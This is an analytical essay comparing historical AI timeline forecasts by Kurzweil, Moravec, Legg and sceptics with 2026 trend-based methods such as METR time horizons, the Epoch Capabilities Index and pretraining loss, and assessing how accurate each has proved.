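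Kurzweil's hardware forecast has failed. His formula predicted that an inflation-adjusted $1,000 would buy 10^16 calculations per second in 2023. The RTX 4090, which cost a little under $1,000 in 2000 dollars, falls short by a factor of about 120. Even in its fastest modes, which use much shorter numbers, it reaches only about a tenth of the target. The forecast missed because it assumed that the doubling time would keep shrinking. Calculations per second for $1,000 doubled about 15 times between his figure for 2000 and the RTX 4090, or once every 18 months, whereas his formula has the doubling time falling from 14 months to 11 over the same period.

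### What did Moravec predict about intelligence?

Moravec's predicted dates for machine intelligence are harder to judge because readers disagree about which dates he predicted. His 1988 book *Mind Children* has a passage headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which implies 2028. In it he estimated the brain's computing power at 10^13 operations per second, a tenth of his later figure. He expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach that speed before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to reach it by 2030.

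In Yudkowsky's imaginary conversation, Moravec says in 1988 that human-level AI should arrive around 2010. Several readers objected that 2010 was Moravec's date for the supercomputer. Some of them took his figure of 40 years as a forecast of intelligent machines. Others thought it referred to the personal computer, and that he expected machines to surpass people in every important way within 50 years, or by 2038. Yudkowsky's version of the forecast failed long ago, while the objectors' two versions are not yet due. The objectors have the better case, because in 1998 Moravec explicitly treated cheap hardware as the condition for humanlike machines.

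In a report for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original sources of early AI predictions and found that people commonly exaggerate how much hype there was. In 1970, for instance, *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it, and the article contained other errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald".

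By 2009 Moravec had pushed his date later. He wrote that reductions in cost and size had slowed since 1990, that a home computer ran at about 10,000 MIPS, and that closing the gap would take another 20 or 30 years, which means 2029 to 2039. He still expected robots to overtake human intelligence well before 2050. Grace knew of no evidence for the slowdown and thought 2015 hardware prices fitted his earlier forecast.

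Moravec most likely lengthened his forecast because he was looking at ordinary processors. By the formula above, 10,000 MIPS is about 8 × 10^9 FLOPS. In the same year, Shane Legg estimated that a PC with two high-end graphics cards could reach about 10^13 FLOPS, more than 1,000 times as much. Graphics cards of this kind, which would later run neural networks, were then becoming available in shops.

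### Marking Kurzweil's predictions

Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, 2029, is still ahead, but his book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) made many shorter-range predictions. Armstrong and colleagues split those for 2009 into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge them in random order. They allowed two years' grace, so anything true by 2011 counted. The volunteers made 531 judgements:

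| Verdict | Share of judgements |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Could not decide | 11% |

Armstrong and colleagues considered it impressive that 42 percent of the statements were true or weakly true, because many were specific. One was that people would harvest idle computers on the internet to form virtual supercomputers with the hardware capacity of a human brain. A separate group of volunteers, who assessed the statements without random ordering, was harsher and marked 57 percent false or weakly false.

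Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned gave him far higher marks, with 102 of 108 predictions correct (94 percent) in one count and 127 of 147 (86 percent) in another. Part of the difference may come from how people count predictions. A reader commenting on *Assessing Kurzweil* pointed out that Kurzweil and Armstrong divided the text into predictions differently. They may also have read the sentences differently, since "X is Y" can mean that X is always, usually or occasionally Y.

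Armstrong and colleagues concluded that Kurzweil's model of exponential progress in computing deserved more trust than his personal judgement, because he had made poor use of feedback. They are convincing about his use of feedback, but showing that the model deserved more trust requires a comparison they didn't make, for example with predictions from 1999 by other technologists who had no such model. Many of Kurzweil's predictions were also about how people would use computers, which can't be derived from a curve of computing power.

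His predictions for 2019, from the same book, did worse. Thirty-four volunteers judged 105 statements and marked about half of them false and only about a quarter true or weakly true. His predictions about virtual reality did especially badly. He predicted that phone calls would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eye, and every volunteer who judged that prediction rejected it.

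### How Shane Legg arrived at 2028

Legg's date has attracted more attention recently, partly because he co-founded DeepMind, now Google's AI laboratory, in 2010. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg (2009) plotted the Linpack speeds of the fastest computers over the previous 50 years and extended the line to 10^18 FLOPS by 2020 and 10^20 before 2030. He concluded that computing power was probably no longer the obstacle, and that the main question was whether researchers could find the right algorithms.

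He turned to neuroscience and machine learning for that. Experts told him that they already had a good idea of how the brain learns from rewards. They understood the cortex much less well, but he guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce models powerful enough to do what the cortex does. He gave 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AGI (artificial general intelligence). The average of his distribution was 2028, because he also gave some probability to the 2030s, and his 90 percent range ran from 2018 to 2036.

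Legg had already been predicting 2025 for ten years, so the date did not come from the chart alone. He took the computing trend mainly as assurance that the hardware would be ready. Carl Shulman asked in the comments how Legg could be 90 percent confident when other experts, including a cognitive scientist at MIT, disagreed. Legg replied that the few people he knew who followed both neuroscience and computing trends had similar estimates, but admitted that this was probably a biased sample.

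His hardware forecast was about two years too early. The first machine to pass 10^18 operations per second on the Linpack benchmark was Frontier, in 2022. It cost about $600 million, while the 3-teraop machine that Bostrom described in 1997 cost $94 million, so higher spending accounted for some of the growth. Linpack speeds are unlikely to reach 10^20 by 2030, since the fastest machine at the end of 2024, El Capitan, reached 1.7 × 10^18. But AI models can use much less precise arithmetic than Linpack does. An Nvidia H100, a chip for AI data centres, performs roughly 10^15 of these less precise operations per second, and in 2024 xAI assembled 100,000 of them, which together perform roughly 10^20.

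Legg's most likely year passed without human-level AI, by his own account. He still gives 2028, as he did in a 2023 interview, Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, but he now distinguishes two kinds of AGI. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, minimal AGI can handle the mental tasks that most people typically perform. Full AGI covers everything human minds have achieved, including new scientific theories and symphonies, and would take another three to six years. In November 2026, he raised the probability of minimal AGI, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

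The 2028 date is for the easier target. If "human-level" means full AGI, Legg's current forecast is the early 2030s.

### Other current dates

Ege Erdil, a prominent sceptic of short timelines, expects a longer wait, but even his forecast has moved at least five years closer in nineteen months. In April 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released an interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu titled "AGI is Still 30 Years Away", and described their forecast as 2045 or later. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation. He also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

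*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by the research organisation RAND, collects other estimates from early 2026. They differ partly because they are estimates of different things.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Legg | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Some leaders of AI laboratories | AGI | 2027 to 2030 |
| Prediction markets and models based on computing trends | AGI | 2030s |
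| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 |
| AI researchers surveyed in 2023 | Machines better than people at every task | Median 2047 |
| The same researchers | Full automation of labour | Median 2116 |

The last two rows come from one survey. It's strange to expect machines to outperform people at every task in 2047 but not to take over the jobs for another 69 years. Some of the delay could reflect the time needed to build and adopt machines, but according to the RAND review, the wording of a question can shift answers by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same. The review also notes that the field has no resolved forecasts to show who is well calibrated.

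### Sceptics and the end of Moore's law

Forecasters have also used Moore's law to argue that human-level AI is far off. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) was an entry in an essay contest run by Open Philanthropy. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders defined transformative AGI as AI that is already doing almost every kind of job for $25 an hour or less. They estimated probabilities for ten necessary steps, from finding the algorithms to escaping war and pandemics, and multiplied them to get 0.4 percent. The contest judges' own estimates ranged from about 10 to 45 percent.

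The least likely step, at 16 percent, was getting the running cost low enough. It depended on several premises about hardware:

- The brain performs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOPS, at least a million times Moravec's figure. Running an equivalent machine in 2023 would have cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour.
- Training it would take between 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP.
- Computing per dollar would improve only 10- to 100-fold in 15 years, because Moore's law was slowing.

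As evidence of the slowdown, they compared Nvidia's A100 chip with its successor, the H100. Over three years, transistor density rose by only half, and the number of transistors per dollar fell slightly. They also cited Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said in 2022 that Moore's law now meant a doubling every five years.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were right that transistor progress had slowed, but price-performance has improved faster than they expected. Epoch AI estimates that it improves 49 percent a year for AI chips, which would be about a 400-fold gain over 15 years. Even the low end of Epoch's range, 36 percent, would be a 100-fold gain, which was Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's best case. Nvidia has found gains without relying only on better transistors. Its generation of chips after the H100 joins two large pieces of silicon in one package and can calculate with four-bit numbers.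 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders had said they were much less sure about chip design than about manufacturing.

Still, a 400-fold improvement would only bring their machine down to between $600 and $6,000 an hour. Their estimate of the brain's computation matters more, and recent models cast doubt on its usefulness. Their range for training is at least 10,000 times higher than Kaplan's figure of less than 10^26 FLOP for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. These models do a lot of skilled programming, which suggests that much intellectual work needs far less computation than a detailed copy of the brain's activity would. They do not refute the range, though, because they are not transformative AGI.

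Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave only a 40 percent chance that machines would learn jobs faster than people do, because many skills seem to require practice in sequence. A cook, for example, has to taste one soufflé before improving the next. This premise also looks weaker now, because developers have got around the problem for much office work by training models on existing text and on large numbers of practice problems in parallel. Cooking and other physical work may prove harder.

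The slowdown in chips explains only part of the 0.4 percent. Setting the running-cost step alone to certain raises the answer to just 2.5 percent, and making the mass production of chips and power certain as well raises it to 5.4 percent. The other eight steps account for most of why the figure is so low, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that multiplying a long chain of probabilities nearly always gives a small number. Their forecast can't be scored until transformative AGI arrives or 2043 comes, whichever is first. If it arrives by 2043, a judge who said 45 percent will have given it over 100 times the probability they did.

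Some sceptics' arguments did not depend on Moore's law ending. In *Singularity review repost*, a reprint of his review of Kurzweil's 2005 book, the economist John Quiggin took the law seriously but doubted that the Singularity was near. He thought the effect of cheap computing depended on how much more of it people would buy as the price fell. If total spending on computing fell, computing would become almost free and the rest of the economy would carry on as before, but if spending rose, computing would spread through the economy and could produce unprecedented growth.

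Quiggin also warned that some problems, such as weather forecasting, need exponentially more computation to improve steadily, so even Moore's law would bring only gradual progress on them. He judged the Singularity "still best considered as science fiction" but thought that even a small chance of such growth was worth planning for. Spending on AI training has since grown rapidly as computation got cheaper, which fits his second case, although better algorithms have also increased demand.

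### Does a nearly right date support the method?

If human-level AI arrives in the late 2020s, Moravec's and Legg's dates will look very accurate. But the machines will have come about differently from how Moravec imagined. AI developers spend enormous sums on data centres, and training alone is far beyond his $1,000 computer. A computer running at 10^14 operations per second would need about 32,000 years to perform 10^26 operations. Even the training computer Moravec suggested for factories, which would be 1,000 times faster, would need about 32 years.

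Bostrom's account of the software was also inaccurate. He guessed that by about 2012 neuroscientists would know enough about the brain's learning rules for programmers to imitate them. He thought backpropagation, the standard way of training artificial neural networks, "doesn't scale well" beyond a few thousand neurons. Developers now use it to train networks with billions of adjustable numbers.

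Moravec's date could therefore turn out to be right because his errors offset each other. Omitting most of the cost of training should have made his date too early, while omitting the rise in spending and the speed of algorithmic progress should have made it too late. Nothing in his method ensured that these errors would cancel, so an accurate date would be weak evidence that the same calculation would work again.

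Someone who knew nothing about chips could have done about as well by predicting human-level AI in about twenty years, as was common among Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions. Legg's average of 2028 was 19 years away in 2009, and the start of Moravec's decade was 22 years away in 1998.

Many older forecasts were too early. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would transform science by 1978, and in 1970 he moved the date for an ultraintelligent machine to about 1994, give or take ten years. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists that Muehlhauser describes, 27 percent expected human-level machines within 20 years and another 32 percent within 20 to 50. Only the 42 percent who said more than 50 years have been right so far.

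Good's 1962 guess at the price, between about $50 million and $5 billion, is much closer than Moravec's $1,000 to what companies now spend to train a leading model.

Legg's forecast gives the computing trend more support than Moravec's does, because he made separate, checkable predictions about hardware and algorithms. The hardware arrived two years later than he predicted. He also expected machine learning to produce powerful general models within ten years, and in 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, an early language model that could write passable paragraphs on almost any subject. He was right that such models would come from machine learning, though none of the methods he listed became the basis of today's models. He learned this from following research on learning and the brain, since the supercomputer chart showed only that the machines would be fast enough.

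## Do the trend lines now used for AI escape the same objections?

Most forecasters in 2026 measure what AI models can do, plot the results against the models' release dates and extend the line, instead of starting from chips. This avoids the weakest step in the older forecasts, where Moravec had to estimate the brain's speed and then assume that software would turn equal speed into intelligence. A trend in measured ability requires neither, because the measurements already include the combined effects of better chips, larger budgets and better algorithms.

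However, the best-known trend in AI ability begins in 2019, while Moore's law has about sixty years of data. Forecasters also have to decide which abilities to measure, which is harder than counting transistors.

### Measuring ability in human working time

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. It tracks the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

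1. METR collects self-contained tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed.
3. The AI model attempts each task six times, with tools such as the ability to run programs.
4. METR fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time, and finds the task length at which the chance is 50 percent.

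The curve has a standard form called logistic. With t as the human time and H as the 50 percent horizon, it is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / H)^b)

where b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, METR measured a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of only 25 minutes, as the forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two numbers make b about 0.8.

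A two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the model works, and models usually finish much faster than people. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean a model has an even chance on every two-hour task. The professionals also came to each task without knowing the project, so METR compares a model with a new hire, not with someone who has worked on the same code for years.

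Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon measure and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizon grew faster among newer models. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the doubling time depends on the starting year and on whether METR used its original tasks or a revised set.

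| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (older models keep their original scores) |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), another METR update, published in November, used longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold a year, compared with a little over threefold when it doubles every seven months.

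### One score for many tests

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) depends less on any one set of tasks because it combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single score. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 analysis. Its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. The previous record was 169, so the gain equals about four months of progress at that rate.

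The scores are less exact than this suggests. The 169 was GPT-6 Astra's score, but Lee had put the model at 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Those three points equal more than two months on the trend. Lee also calculated separate scores of 170 for mathematics and 164 for software, which put the model about five months further along in mathematics than in software.

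The line's slope roughly doubled in 2024. That year, developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and began to use much more reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards successful attempts. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds an acceleration in other measures too, but a straight line best fits results on WeirdML, a test that gives a model five attempts at writing working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests this is because developers had not been training models for such restricted conditions.

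### How well a model predicts text

Before a model learns to follow requests, its developers train it to predict the next piece of text in a huge collection. This stage is called pretraining. The loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen:

loss = average of −log(probability the model gave to what came next)

A model that always gives the right continuation a probability of one in ten has a loss of 2.3, using natural logarithms. A lower loss is better. Unlike many benchmarks, this measure has no perfect score that models can reach, which is one reason it has remained useful.

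OpenAI published its pretraining losses in November 2026, and METR analysed them. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. They fitted two straight lines, in which the loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. At the later rate, the loss falls more in nine months than it did in four years at the earlier rate.

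The data showing this apparently dramatic acceleration come from one company. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI spent two years failing to make larger pretraining runs work, then solved the problem around March 2026 and released two years of accumulated research at once. If so, the steep part of the graph shows a company catching up and should flatten again. We can't yet tell from a single bend whether this is a recovery or a new trend.

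Loss also misses improvements that come from an important later part of training, reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but o3 had a capability score of 149 compared with GPT-4o's 127, largely because of reinforcement learning.

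### From a time horizon to a year

A forecaster can turn a time horizon into a date with the same doubling formula as before, using a task length where Moravec used the speed of the brain. For example, going from a one-day task of 8 hours to a one-year task of 2,000 hours is a 250-fold increase, or about eight doublings. That would take 4.6 years if each doubling takes seven months, or 2.4 years if each takes 3.6 months.

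The calculation assumes that the time horizon's doubling time stays fixed. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of this kind, assumed that it would shrink, so that by 2027 AI could do software tasks that take people years. In this detailed scenario for the arrival of superhuman AI, AI then takes over much of AI research, which speeds up progress further. The scenario was based partly on extrapolated trends and partly on wargames and expert advice. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later.

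The table adds a simple version of faster growth to the example, in which each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the last.

| Doubling time | One-day to one-year task | One-day to 100-year task |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months throughout | 4.6 years | 8.5 years |
| 3.6 months throughout | 2.4 years | 4.4 years |
| 3.6 months at first, then 10% shorter each time | 1.7 years | 2.4 years |

In the last row, the doubling times are 3.6 months, 3.24 months, 2.9 months and so on. Their total never exceeds 36 months, so the formula gives an infinite horizon after three years. That could make some sense, because an AI that planned and corrected its mistakes as well as people do might manage tasks of any length, given enough time. But the choice of growth curve then largely determines the predicted date, whatever AI is required to do.

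METR found that an exponential curve, which has a fixed doubling time, fitted the results up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which reaches infinity on a definite date. In August 2025 another user in tdo's thread pointed out that the faster-than-exponential line in *AI 2027* put the 80 percent horizon at four hours by the end of the year. GPT-5 had just scored 25 minutes, and the user doubted that any model would reach eight times that in 2025.

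Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that the horizon reached three hours in April 2026. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would have passed four hours in about June, roughly half a year behind the *AI 2027* line. But at seven months per doubling, GPT-5's 25-minute horizon would have grown to less than an hour by April. The measured horizon fell between the two curves, and METR had changed some of its tasks in the meantime.

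### Few points and chosen tasks

Moore drew his first graph with four or five points, and the recent part of METR's graph doesn't have many more. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives new estimates for 14 models, 11 of them the best of their time. That is enough to show rapid growth but not to establish when its pace changed. In August 2025, ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* put the doubling time at 135 days for that year, 185 for 2024 and about 210 historically. The faster growth in 2025 might have been a lasting acceleration or a single unusually fast year.

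Six months later, the essay *METR Time Horizons* calculated that the horizon was growing tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers had been increasing their spending on reinforcement learning from a low level, and could not increase it as quickly once it took up a large share of their computing budgets. The slowdown had not come by November 2026, when the horizon was doubling every 3.6 months, which is still tenfold growth a year.

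The choice of tasks also affects the results. When METR revised its tasks, the estimated horizon of an early version of GPT-4 fell by 35 percent and that of a later version by 57 percent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 percent. The estimated doubling time for the period since 2023 fell by a fifth. The biggest problem is with long tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks in the revised set that take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest. In February 2026 it estimated the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Three months later it warned that any estimate above 16 hours was unreliable.

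These errors affect the level of the curve much more than its slope. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertain human times and for people who had failed at a task. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that is only 1.2 doublings, or four to eight months. Forecasters made the same argument about errors in the brain's speed, but it is far more convincing here because the error is much smaller.

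One bias could still affect the slope. If METR gave its harder tasks to its better programmers, those programmers would have finished faster than the others could have, and the tasks would look shorter than they are. The newest models would then have longer horizons than METR reports. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more of METR's data.

The complaint that Moore's law describes a single industry also applies to a trend built on software tasks. METR partly answered it in *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which covers other kinds of work, including driving and operating a computer through its screen, though with less reliable data. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but very different time horizons, and it expects horizons for economically valuable work to vary by several powers of ten. A field that lags by a factor of 1,000 is ten doublings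 behind, or three years at the current pace and almost six at the old one.

A harder objection to answer is that METR's usual tasks have answers a computer can check. Developers use the same sort of task for reinforcement learning, so the measurements may favour what models have practised. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* suggests that the acceleration seen since 2024 in both the ECI and the time horizon may come from this shared flaw. If so, the agreement between the two measures is weaker support than it seems.

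METR's November update tried to correct for this with tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. But METR rated the work of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on the design task "borderline above the bar", while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. There are not yet enough tasks of this kind to fit a trend to them.

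Anyone tracking these trends also has to keep changing the tests. RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years because models get nearly everything right. People extended Moore's law from components to speed and price partly to keep it accurate. With AI, even an honest researcher has to replace the tasks regularly, and each replacement can accidentally change the trend.

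### Is there a mechanism now?

Nobody has explained why the time horizon should double every 7 months or every 3.6 months. We don't know for certain why long tasks are harder for AI. One simple idea is that a model has the same small chance of making a fatal mistake in every minute of work. Its chance of success would then halve each time the task grew by the length of the model's 50 percent horizon, and its 80 percent horizon would be 32 percent of its 50 percent horizon. GPT-5's 80 percent horizon would be 44 minutes, but METR measured 25 minutes, so the idea is at best incomplete.

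A better-developed account of why progress might speed up is that AI now helps with AI research, which produces better AI. METR investigated this at Anthropic in 2026. Cotra (2026) reports in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that METR found that progress on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI had been about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before, and that AI was probably the main reason progress was still so fast.

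Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the investigation, calculated how much help the researchers must be getting:

1. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms. If only the algorithms sped up, they must be improving two to three times as fast as before to double the total.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, doubling the work alone speeds up discovery by only the square root of two. The amount of work must therefore have grown by the square of two to three, or four- to ninefold.
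3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so maintaining the faster pace takes still more work, perhaps ten times the original amount.

The tenfold estimate agrees with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put the speedup at about twelvefold. If the speedup keeps compounding, what Cotra calls a "naive" extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She also says the tenfold estimate is very uncertain.

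Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback loop between AI and AI research into three links: better AI does more research work, more work produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. This is a causal model, which Moore's law did not provide for AI, and people can question each of its steps. Davidson thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. The second could still fail if researchers run short of computing power for experiments, in which case faster work would not keep speeding up progress.

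Nostalgebraist, in a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, doubts that the loop explains any of the acceleration. The pace of progress roughly doubled at OpenAI in 2024 and at Anthropic in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so the best models are not now improving at four times the original pace. Anthropic may have started large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. In that case the new line should stay straight, and the faster-than-exponential curves are wrong.

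Outsiders can't settle this question with the evidence available to them, whereas with Moore's law anyone could at least count the transistors. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### What length of task is human-level?

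Kurzweil placed the Singularity at the point where machines would have a billion times the power of all human brains, which is an arbitrary threshold. Forecasters who use time horizons also have to choose a threshold, because a person can spend a day, a year or a career on one project. The table above shows that moving the goal from a one-year task to a 100-year task delays the predicted date by between eight months and four years.

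The success rate matters just as much. An employer might accept a freelancer who fails at half of all jobs if someone can check the work cheaply, but would not accept a bookkeeper who fails that often. On the curve fitted for GPT-5, the horizon is 137 minutes at 50 percent success, 25 minutes at 80 percent, and about 30 seconds at 99 percent. The last figure is an extrapolation. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short. Still, if the curve is roughly right, a forecaster who requires 99 percent success must wait eight doublings longer than one who accepts 50 percent, which is 2.4 years at the current pace and nearly five at the old one.

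A task length means something even to people who have never heard of METR. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that the ECI resembles an IQ score. Its points are not equal units of intelligence, and statistical assumptions determine how far apart 160 and 174 are. At 14 points a year, a forecaster can extend the line to 200 by late 2028 without knowing what a model with that score could do. Pretraining loss has the same problem.

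### Shorter horizons in real work

Inside AI companies, the measured horizon is far shorter than the trend suggests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Naam (2026) used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their employees' use of AI. According to Faisal's summary, models succeeded 80 percent of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. METR's older tasks had become too easy for the models, so Naam compared these figures with horizons that forecasters had estimated from the models' ECI scores. The estimates were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. The horizons in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times too long.

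One of the three objections Naam lists to his comparison is that the ECI may be a poor guide to time horizons. The numbers don't support this very well. His ratio implies an estimate of about nine hours for OpenAI's model. METR measured a time horizon of a working week for GPT-6 Astra at 50 percent success, which would become about seven hours at 80 percent if the curve has the same shape as GPT-5's. The two estimates are too close for the conversion from ECI to time horizon to account for a factor of 33.

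Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. Anthropic hasn't released comparable data, but Lee's scores put its best model two points behind OpenAI's at the time, so a 33-fold lead seems very unlikely.

The remaining objection is that some of the tasks employees set may be impossible. If a tenth of them are, a model has to complete 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, which on GPT-5's curve cuts the measured horizon by more than half. If 19 percent are impossible, the cut is about 40-fold, more than enough to explain the gap at OpenAI. Real requests are often vague or lack necessary information, so impossible tasks could explain a good part of the gap, though probably not all of it.

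Other evidence suggests that tests overstate what AI can do. METR found that models score substantially lower when people judge the whole piece of work than when a program checks it. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

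A factor of 33 to 41 is about five doublings, so if the gap stays that size, real work is some 18 months behind the tests at the current pace, which would be a modest correction to a forecast. But Naam finds that the gap is widening, because the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations did. If that continues, forecasters have overestimated the growth rate as well as the current level, and adding a fixed delay will not correct their dates. This finding rests on four months of data from one company, so it is open to the same complaint about few data points as the trends Naam criticises.

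### Forecasts that were too slow

Benjamin Todd, whose estimates of time horizons from ECI scores are among those Naam criticises, reached nearly the opposite conclusion a month earlier. He compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own and those of a panel he had joined in August 2025, with what happened. Most forecasts had predicted slower progress than occurred. The general public and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events, underestimated AI the most.

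| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

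Leaders of AI companies were somewhat too optimistic, since developments they expected within six months took six to 18 months. By the estimate Todd cites, events have moved at 70 to 90 percent of the pace in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts, even though it described an unusually fast scenario.

Forecasters who simply followed trends also underestimated progress. In March 2025, Todd extrapolated existing trends to the end of 2026, and several of his forecasts were too low. He says this was because he was unsure whether the faster growth since 2024 would last, so he chose values between the old trend and the new one. Cotra (2026) explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the long-run trend implied a 50 percent horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January she raised this to 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40.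 By November the best models had reached about 40 hours, or a working week.

METR's own forecast was also too slow. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) forecast that AI would handle a wide range of week-long tasks if the trend continued for another two to four years. On METR's software tasks, AI reached that length in about 20 months. At one doubling every seven months, going from about an hour to a week would have taken 37 months, so the forecast date was almost a year and a half too late. By comparison, Farmer and Lafond's formula puts the typical error of a ten-year forecast of transistor prices at 2.3 years. So far, progress in AI has been much less regular than progress in chips.

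Naam and Todd can both be right, because they mostly measure different things. Todd's forecasters underestimated test scores, while Naam's overestimated how well those scores carry over to ordinary work. The main exception is revenue, where *AI 2027* has the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, and Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Customers would hardly pay that much if the gains existed only on tests, though they can profit from an AI that handles 15-minute jobs well.

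Mathematics is the clearest example of an advance that was hard to foresee from trend lines. In a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had put the chance of this by the end of 2027 at 7 percent, although he followed the benchmarks closely and expected fast progress. He had thought that models might do well on hard problems with known answers and still lack original insight. He could not tell from how fast test scores were rising when AI would be able to do something the tests had never measured.

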